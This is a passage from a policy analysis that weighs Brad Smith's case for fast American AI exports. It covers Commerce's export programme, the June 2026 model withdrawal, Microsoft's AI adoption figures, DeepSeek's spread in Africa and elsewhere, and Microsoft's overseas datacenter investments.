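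Microsoft is an even clearer example, because Smith announced the company's plans to invest in 14 countries six months before the programme existed. If Microsoft now sells a package in one of them, Commerce will need some reason to think that the sale depended on its help. ITIF argued for a light touch on the grounds that American companies were already winning such deals, but the same point supports the suspicion that many of them need no help.

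Winter-Levy and Tawil also complained that the call named no priority countries and barely explained what "national interest" meant. This is mostly fair, but the call did contain a useful test. A bid would generally be stronger if it identified real demand in a market where American engagement could influence a choice between American technology and technology from a country of concern. A datacenter in South Korea would presumably do badly on that test. But Commerce could also approve bids for any other market, and it has not explained publicly how it weighed those against bids that met the test.

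They proposed that Commerce publish a list of large, strategically important countries at risk of depending on Chinese technology, and require each company to identify the obstacle blocking its deal and explain how federal help would remove it. In rare cases the government could start a deal itself by finding out what a foreign partner needs, inviting American companies to respond and letting the partner choose. They wanted the programme to give the standing packages clearer direction or put more effort into single deals.

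These proposals are sensible, but as Winter-Levy and Tawil acknowledge, the deals that most need public support often have the weakest business case. Microsoft and G42's planned one-gigawatt datacenter in Kenya, part of the partnership that Smith presented as a model for Africa, has reportedly stalled. The think tank IFP cites this case to argue that companies should match projects to real demand and offer smaller ones where appropriate. A Commerce official trying to avoid both South Korea and another stalled project like Kenya's would have a fairly narrow range to choose from.

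Commerce does not appear to have answered the criticism directly. In its July statement, it said it would judge every application by the criteria it had already published, which in effect ruled out changing them for the first round. The single-deal phase moves towards what Winter-Levy and Tawil wanted, but Commerce had promised it in April, before they wrote.

### Buyers who fear dependence

A foreign government may want American technology and still dislike relying on Washington. In *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution*, published in April 2026 by CNAS, another Washington think tank, Scanlon and Chilukuri write that buyers worry that American authorities could get at their data and that American companies could shut off a service with a "kill switch". That February, delegates from more than 100 countries had adopted a declaration in favour of AI sovereignty, which it defined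 as "complete independence" from foreign technology platforms. The Trump administration had argued that real sovereignty means owning and using the best technology, an argument CNAS thought clever but unlikely to persuade anyone.

Microsoft has already lost business over possible American access to customers' data. Winter-Levy and Tawil write that France put its national Health Data Hub on Microsoft's Azure cloud, faced years of controversy over this risk, and eventually moved to a French supplier. They worry that packages endorsed by the US government will make such objections easier to raise.

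CNAS proposes four remedies:

- **Security.** The programme should help to pay for confidential computing, which lets a customer process data in an American company's cloud without the company being able to see it.
- **Resilience.** American officials should explain the risk of keeping all of a country's data at home. When Iranian strikes took down two of Amazon's three datacenters in the UAE, local rules on where data could be stored limited the use of backups abroad.
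- **Openness.** The menu should include American open-weight models, which customers can run on their own machines.
- **Partnership.** Bids with credible local companies should have a better chance of financial support. In Honduras, the American company MeetKai worked through the state telecoms operator.

The call had done some of this before CNAS wrote. It allowed open-weight models, required bidders to describe their privacy and security measures, and let them describe any local partners. It did not offer extra credit for having local partners.

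Confidential computing protects a hospital's records from an American cloud company, but the hospital still loses the service if the company turns it off. An open-weight model on the hospital's own servers keeps working whatever the US government decides. But the hospital may have to accept a less capable model, and the developer loses much of its control over misuse.

### The withdrawal of June 2026

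CNAS conceded that fears of a shut-off might be overblown. Two months later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Stan (2026) reports in *Brad Smith* that the withdrawal was worldwide and that officials cited a cybersecurity risk. The models returned on 1 July. Officials also pressed OpenAI to delay the public launch of its GPT-5.6 models, which went first to partners the government had vetted.

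An executive order that month had called for a voluntary framework for government access to new models and stated that it created no licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) nevertheless describes the result as licensing in practice.

This tested Smith's argument about reliable supply more seriously than the AI Diffusion Rule had. The rule's caps would have limited how many new chips a Polish company could buy, but the company would have kept the chips it already had. In June customers lost models they were using. The interruption lasted less than three weeks and other American models remained available, so it probably did little practical harm to most customers. But a government deciding whether to run its tax office on an American model would still have learned that the US government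 could withdraw one at short notice.

The American AI Exports Program does not protect against this. If Commerce had already approved a package built on Fable 5, the package's customers would have lost the model along with everyone else, because designation does not guarantee an export licence or other authorisation. Commerce could reduce the risk by requiring each package to include a second model, or an open-weight one that the customer can keep running, but it has announced no such requirement.

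In November, the US government again sent other countries a mixed message. While Commerce was inviting foreign governments to choose from its menu of AI exports, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) warned that countries tolerating evasion of the new chip rule could face import restrictions or tighter export controls. There may be good security reasons for the warning, but governments that receive both messages have to judge how much to trust the invitation.

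### Smith's changing position on regulation

In his January 2025 post, Smith warned against "heavy-handed regulations" at home. In July 2026, he instead criticized American policy as "regulation without transparent or complete rules," telling Fortune at a summit in Geneva that businesses can't plan without rules. Stan reports that Smith thought Washington was right to act on the concern about Fable 5 but objected to its use of export controls.

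This is consistent with his view of the chip caps, which he had also opposed because they made supply unpredictable, though he accepted restrictions on security grounds.

*Microsoft president says AI faces fewer safety rules than milk* (Revell, 2026) reports that Smith went further in October, calling for global regulation of AI, including an emergency brake for developers and reports of incidents. In the January post, he had mainly asked Washington to clear the way for American companies. Now he was asking governments to impose new duties on them. This doesn't strictly contradict the post, since Smith had never opposed all regulation, but it is a real change of emphasis, probably in response to more capable models as well as to the events of June.

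It also complicates his case for exporting fast. An emergency brake would be another way to interrupt a service that foreign customers depend on, and global rules would need China's cooperation to work well. If the fastest first mover wins, each country has a reason not to use the brake first. Smith's July complaint suggests how he might reconcile the brake with fast exports. Governments could publish in advance who may stop a model, on what evidence and for how long. Washington could still cut off a foreign customer under such rules, but the customer could judge that risk before signing a contract.

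## Who is winning users outside the West

Smith described the race with China as a contest for customers, so counting the people who use each country's AI is a fair way to test his argument. Microsoft's estimates, the best known, suggest that the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek has few users in North America and Europe, dominates in some countries that American companies barely serve, and is gaining users in Africa. DeepSeek gained these users in a different way than Smith predicted. So far, there is little evidence that either country can keep its users just because it reached them first.

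### How Microsoft counts users

In *Measuring AI Diffusion*, Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025) start with anonymised data from Windows computers whose owners let Microsoft collect it. They calculate the share of users who visit any of 19 AI services, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and DeepSeek. They leave out anyone with less than 90 minutes of recorded use in a month, because people who mainly use another device would lower the figure.

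They then scale this up to everyone aged 15 to 64, using estimates of how many people have a computer and how much of each country's web traffic comes from phones. Finally, they adjust for people counted twice. If 10 per cent of a country uses AI on a computer and 12 per cent on a phone, they assume that 1.2 per cent do both, for a total of 20.8 per cent. But someone who uses AI on one device is more likely to use it on the other, so the total is probably slightly too high.

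Microsoft's estimates of AI use are weakest in the places that matter most to Smith's argument. Microsoft has no direct measure of AI use on phones, though many Africans go online by phone. When it has too little data on a country, it uses a regional average, so Nigeria, Ghana and Mali all have the same figure.

Misra and colleagues also warn that their data on China, like their data on Russia and Iran, is incomplete. Their list of services includes DeepSeek, Baidu's ERNIE Bot and Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen but leaves out Doubao and Kimi, two other popular Chinese chatbots. They estimated that the share of Chinese people using AI rose from 8 to 20 per cent after DeepSeek's launch in January 2025, but Microsoft's next report put it at 16.3 per cent for the second half of that year.

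The method also misses people who use AI without visiting one of the listed services. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) notes that the method excludes AI built into other software. If a bank in Lagos downloads a Chinese model and builds its own assistant with it, the assistant's users aren't counted. People who use Copilot only inside Word aren't counted either, so the method also misses some use of American AI.

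### Adoption at home

The table shows the estimated share of people aged 15 to 64 who use generative AI. The 2025 figures come from Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026), and the early 2026 figures come from its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). Microsoft published the second-quarter results in September. Most of the second-quarter figures here come from Nam (2026), in *[Graphic News] S. Korea ranks 12th in global AI adoption*, and the American one comes from IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

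| | Jan–June 2025 | July–Dec 2025 | Jan–Mar 2026 | Apr–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 15.1% | 16.3% | 17.8% | 18.8% |
| Global North | 22.9% | 24.7% | 27.5% | 28.8% |
| Global South | 13.1% | 14.1% | 15.4% | 16.2% |
| UAE | 59.4% | 64.0% | 70.1% | 73.3% |
| South Korea | 25.9% | 30.7% | 37.1% | 40.6% |
| United States | 26.3% | 28.3% | 31.3% | 33.0% |
| US rank | 23rd | 24th | 21st | 21st |

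In the September results, American AI use rose by 1.7 percentage points in the quarter, compared with 1.0 for the world. Only the country's rank stalled, though the trade publication MediaPost ran the results under the headline *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026).

Small, rich countries take most of the top places for AI use. In the first quarter, the United States was slightly ahead of Germany and Italy, but Misra and colleagues found that Americans use AI less than people in other countries with similar incomes. So although the United States has the strongest AI companies, its use of AI is fairly ordinary. Microsoft itself concluded that leading in innovation and infrastructure is not enough to produce broad adoption, which is close to Ding's argument.

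The Bank of Korea surveyed 16,342 workers in August and September 2026 and found that 66.5 per cent used generative AI in their jobs, compared with 43 per cent in the United States (송, 2026, *한국, AI 업무활용률 ‘최고’… 66.5%로 美 43% 등 앞서*). These figures are higher than Microsoft's partly because they cover only workers, but both sources put South Korea well ahead.

Neither source shows how much AI raises productivity, which is what Ding's theory is about. Microsoft's figures count a teenager who asks ChatGPT for homework help the same as an engineer who uses it all day.

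Within the United States, the gap in AI use between metropolitan and rural counties is about as large as the gap between rich and poor countries. Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* puts use at 32.9 per cent in metropolitan counties and 16.2 per cent in rural ones. Use averages 28.6 per cent in counties with many residents aged 18 to 24 and 20.3 per cent elsewhere, a difference Microsoft attributes to colleges and universities. That fits Smith's emphasis on colleges, though young people might use AI more wherever they live.

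Smith discussed the rural gap with Juan Lavista Ferres, Microsoft's chief data scientist, in Tools and Weapons' *Special Edition*. Lavista Ferres said that many American counties use AI less than a lot of countries in sub-Saharan Africa, even though the counties have electricity and internet access. He did not think anyone knew why. Smith suggested that rural areas' lower trust in AI could explain it, and they agreed that this was still a hypothesis.

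Smith's most specific promise on skills was that Microsoft would train 2.5 million Americans in 2025. Microsoft does not appear to have published a final count. In July 2025 it launched Microsoft Elevate, a programme that aimed to help 20 million people, not only Americans, earn AI credentials within two years.

Even if Microsoft kept the original promise, the training would have had little effect on national AI use. The trainees would have made up a little over 1 per cent of working-age Americans, and some must already have been using AI. By comparison, American use rose by 2 percentage points in the second half of 2025 alone. Training could still have improved how well people used AI, but Microsoft's estimates wouldn't measure that.

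### Where DeepSeek has spread

In its report on 2025, Microsoft estimated DeepSeek's market share at 89 per cent in China, 56 per cent in Belarus, 49 per cent in Cuba and 43 per cent in Russia. The Chinese figure is probably too high, because the published list of services leaves out Doubao and Kimi.

The other three are large shares of small markets. Only 8 per cent of working-age Russians used any of the listed services, so if market share means share of users, about 3.4 per cent used DeepSeek. American services also face restrictions in these places, so DeepSeek did not have to compete with ChatGPT on equal terms.

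Africa is a better test because American companies can compete in most of it. Microsoft estimated that DeepSeek use was two to four times as high there as in other regions, but did not give the baseline figure. If DeepSeek had 5 per cent of the market elsewhere, it would have had 10 to 20 per cent in Africa. That would be a substantial share, though most African users would still be choosing something else.

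In January 2026, the month Microsoft published these estimates, Smith told the Financial Times that Chinese companies were outpacing American ones outside the West. It is plausible that they are gaining users faster there, but Microsoft's figures don't show that China has overtaken the United States in most non-Western countries. In its post introducing the report, Microsoft described a race between the two countries to get their own models adopted. Microsoft has an interest in describing it this way, because Chinese gains abroad strengthen its case for help from Washington.

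Download counts provide independent evidence about the models that Microsoft's method misses. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre and colleagues (2025) found that Chinese developers had recently overtaken American ones on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, with about 17 per cent of downloads against 16. Downloads don't show how many people use a model, since one company may serve it to millions while another downloads it repeatedly for testing. But the result supports Smith's view that China was gaining ground, and suggests that counting visits to chatbots understates China's gains.

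### The route China took

Smith expected China to win over developing countries with subsidised chips and locally built datacenters. DeepSeek instead offered a free chatbot that needed no credit card and released its model under a licence that lets almost anyone use and change it. An African student could use the chatbot on a phone even if her government had bought no Chinese chips.

Smith was partly right about Huawei. Microsoft reports that Huawei and other Chinese companies promoted DeepSeek in Africa through partnerships and integrated it into telecoms services. Huawei's existing networks probably helped distribute the software. This creates less dependence than Smith described, because people can also use ChatGPT on the same phones and networks.

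DeepSeek's R1 model spreads even more easily than the chatbot because it is open-weight, so a company can run it on its own computers or use it through a cloud provider. Microsoft put R1 on its Azure cloud in January 2025, the same month as Smith's post, so customers who run it there pay an American company to use a Chinese model.

Customers give up less than they once did by choosing an open-weight model. Sebastian Raschka (December 2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, worked out the gap from benchmark scores published by the independent tester Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, released two days earlier, was about six months behind. For a school or a small business, a lag of a few months will often matter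 less than the price.

Removing the chip caps that Smith opposed in early 2025 made it easier to build American datacenters abroad, but it did not give African users a free American chatbot or a better open-weight model. Smith's January 2025 post had no plan for competing on either.

### Does the first mover win?

DeepSeek's rise is evidence against the claim that the fastest first mover will probably win, since ChatGPT had a head start of more than two years. 冯 (2026), in *特稿丨格局重塑、技术主权、实体落地*, a report for China's state news agency Xinhua, cites an estimate by the American data company Sensor Tower that ChatGPT's share of the world market for AI assistants had fallen below half for the first time. The fall shows that being first did not protect ChatGPT's share, but it doesn't show that China is winning, because some of the loss may have gone to other American companies.

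American companies have benefited from this too. Microsoft attributes much of the rapid growth in South Korea's AI use to models that work better in Korean. On a Korean university entrance exam, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored 16, GPT-4o scored 75 and GPT-5 scored 100. ChatGPT images in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company, also spread widely on Korean social media and brought in many new users. People seem to adopt a chatbot when it becomes useful to them, so the quality of the product matters more than an early start.

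How long a customer stays depends on what it would have to replace to switch suppliers. Telecoms equipment is expensive to remove because it is spread across thousands of sites and the network must keep running during the work. In 2022 American regulators estimated that replacing Huawei and ZTE equipment at small American carriers would cost about $5 billion, and Congress did not provide the full amount until the end of 2024. A poorer country with Huawei equipment throughout its national network would find replacing it much harder.

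An AI model is far easier to replace than equipment on a telecom mast. A company can often redirect its software to another model, test the results and adjust its instructions. This takes more work if the company has trained the old model on its own data, and individuals may not want to lose an assistant that remembers them. Switching may get harder as AI takes on more complicated jobs.

Changing cloud provider is harder, because the customer has to move its data, rebuild its security and rewrite software that depends on the old provider's tools. France's move of its Health Data Hub off Azure shows how slow this can be. Smith's argument is strongest for cloud services, where Microsoft also has the most to gain.

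Changing suppliers is harder for a datacenter than for a cloud contract, and easier than for a telecoms network. The building and its power supply last for decades, and software written for Nvidia's chips may not run well on Huawei's. But the chips need replacing within years, which gives the owner a chance to change supplier, and in the meantime the datacenter can run American or Chinese models.

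The Huawei precedent applies reasonably well to clouds and datacenters but poorly to models. A country that rents American computing power may keep doing so for a long time, while its people switch between American and Chinese models whenever one becomes better or cheaper. Smith would have had a good case if he had claimed only that early cloud contracts tend to last.

### Trust and price

Satya Nadella argued in July 2026 that trust will matter more than price, which would give customers another reason to stay with American companies. This is probably true of hospitals, banks and government departments, which have a lot to lose if a supplier misuses their data or cuts off a service. Microsoft applies the same standard to itself. Smith told senators in May 2025 that its employees were not allowed to use DeepSeek's app.

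Customers who care about trust may not choose an American supplier either, which is a problem for Nadella. Xinhua's Feng describes how governments reacted when the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said the withdrawal showed the risk of relying too heavily on American AI. France's prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, announced another €655 million for AI and said the country could not accept new strategic dependence in digital technology. France's domestic intelligence service had decided to replace the American company Palantir with a French supplier.

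Xinhua has good reason to publicise quarrels between the United States and its allies, and governments often scale back plans for independence after announcing them. But Nadella's argument depends on customers like France, which is rich enough to pay for trust and is spending some of its money to avoid American suppliers.

Evidence from Africa suggests that price drives adoption. Microsoft itself lists the fact that DeepSeek is free first among the reasons for its growth there. Without DeepSeek, someone who can't afford a subscription or has no credit card may have only a more limited free chatbot, or none. Trust in the supplier can matter more than price only for customers who can afford either product.

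Open-weight models also let customers use a model without sending their data to the company that made it. A hospital that distrusts DeepSeek's handling of data can run the model on its own servers, so DeepSeek never sees the records. This removes the most obvious objection to a Chinese supplier, though the hospital still has to worry about hidden flaws or political bias in the model.

### What Microsoft has built

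In the January 2025 post, Smith offered three investments as evidence that private American money could compete with Chinese subsidies. The results have been mixed, and weakest in Africa.

In May 2024, Microsoft and G42 announced plans for a geothermal-powered datacenter in Kenya as part of a $1 billion package. The project has reportedly stalled. Its planned eventual capacity of one gigawatt always looked ambitious for a country whose grid peaks at well under three gigawatts. Microsoft estimates that only 8.1 per cent of working-age Kenyans used AI in the second half of 2025, up from 7.8 per cent in the first.

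In their first set of figures, Misra and colleagues estimate that nearly 22 per cent of Kenyans with internet access used AI, so low use in the country as a whole does not mean that Kenyans have no interest in it. In Zambia, the estimate was 34 per cent of people online, compared with 12 per cent of the working-age population. Cheaper internet access would probably bring in more new users than a very large datacenter, although local computing could help businesses and governments that need to keep data in the country.

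The fund with BlackRock and MGX has moved faster, but its founders said in 2024 that they would invest mainly in the United States. In October 2025 the fund agreed to buy Aligned Data Centers, an American company with sites in North and South America, in a deal valued at about $40 billion. Part of that price pays for existing datacenters, so it overstates how much new computing capacity the deal will create.

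The promise to invest more than $35 billion in 14 countries within three years is harder to judge, because Smith gave a total without a schedule for each country, and three years from the date of the post would end in January 2028. Microsoft has continued to spend abroad. In November 2025 Smith put its investment in the UAE at $15.2 billion between 2023 and the end of 2029, including money already spent.

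The UAE is rich, ranks first in Microsoft's table of AI use and has a government eager to pay for more, so private capital was always likely to go there. Kenya is more like the countries where Smith expected China to compete with subsidies, and DeepSeek has been able to offer Kenyans a chatbot without waiting for a local datacenter.
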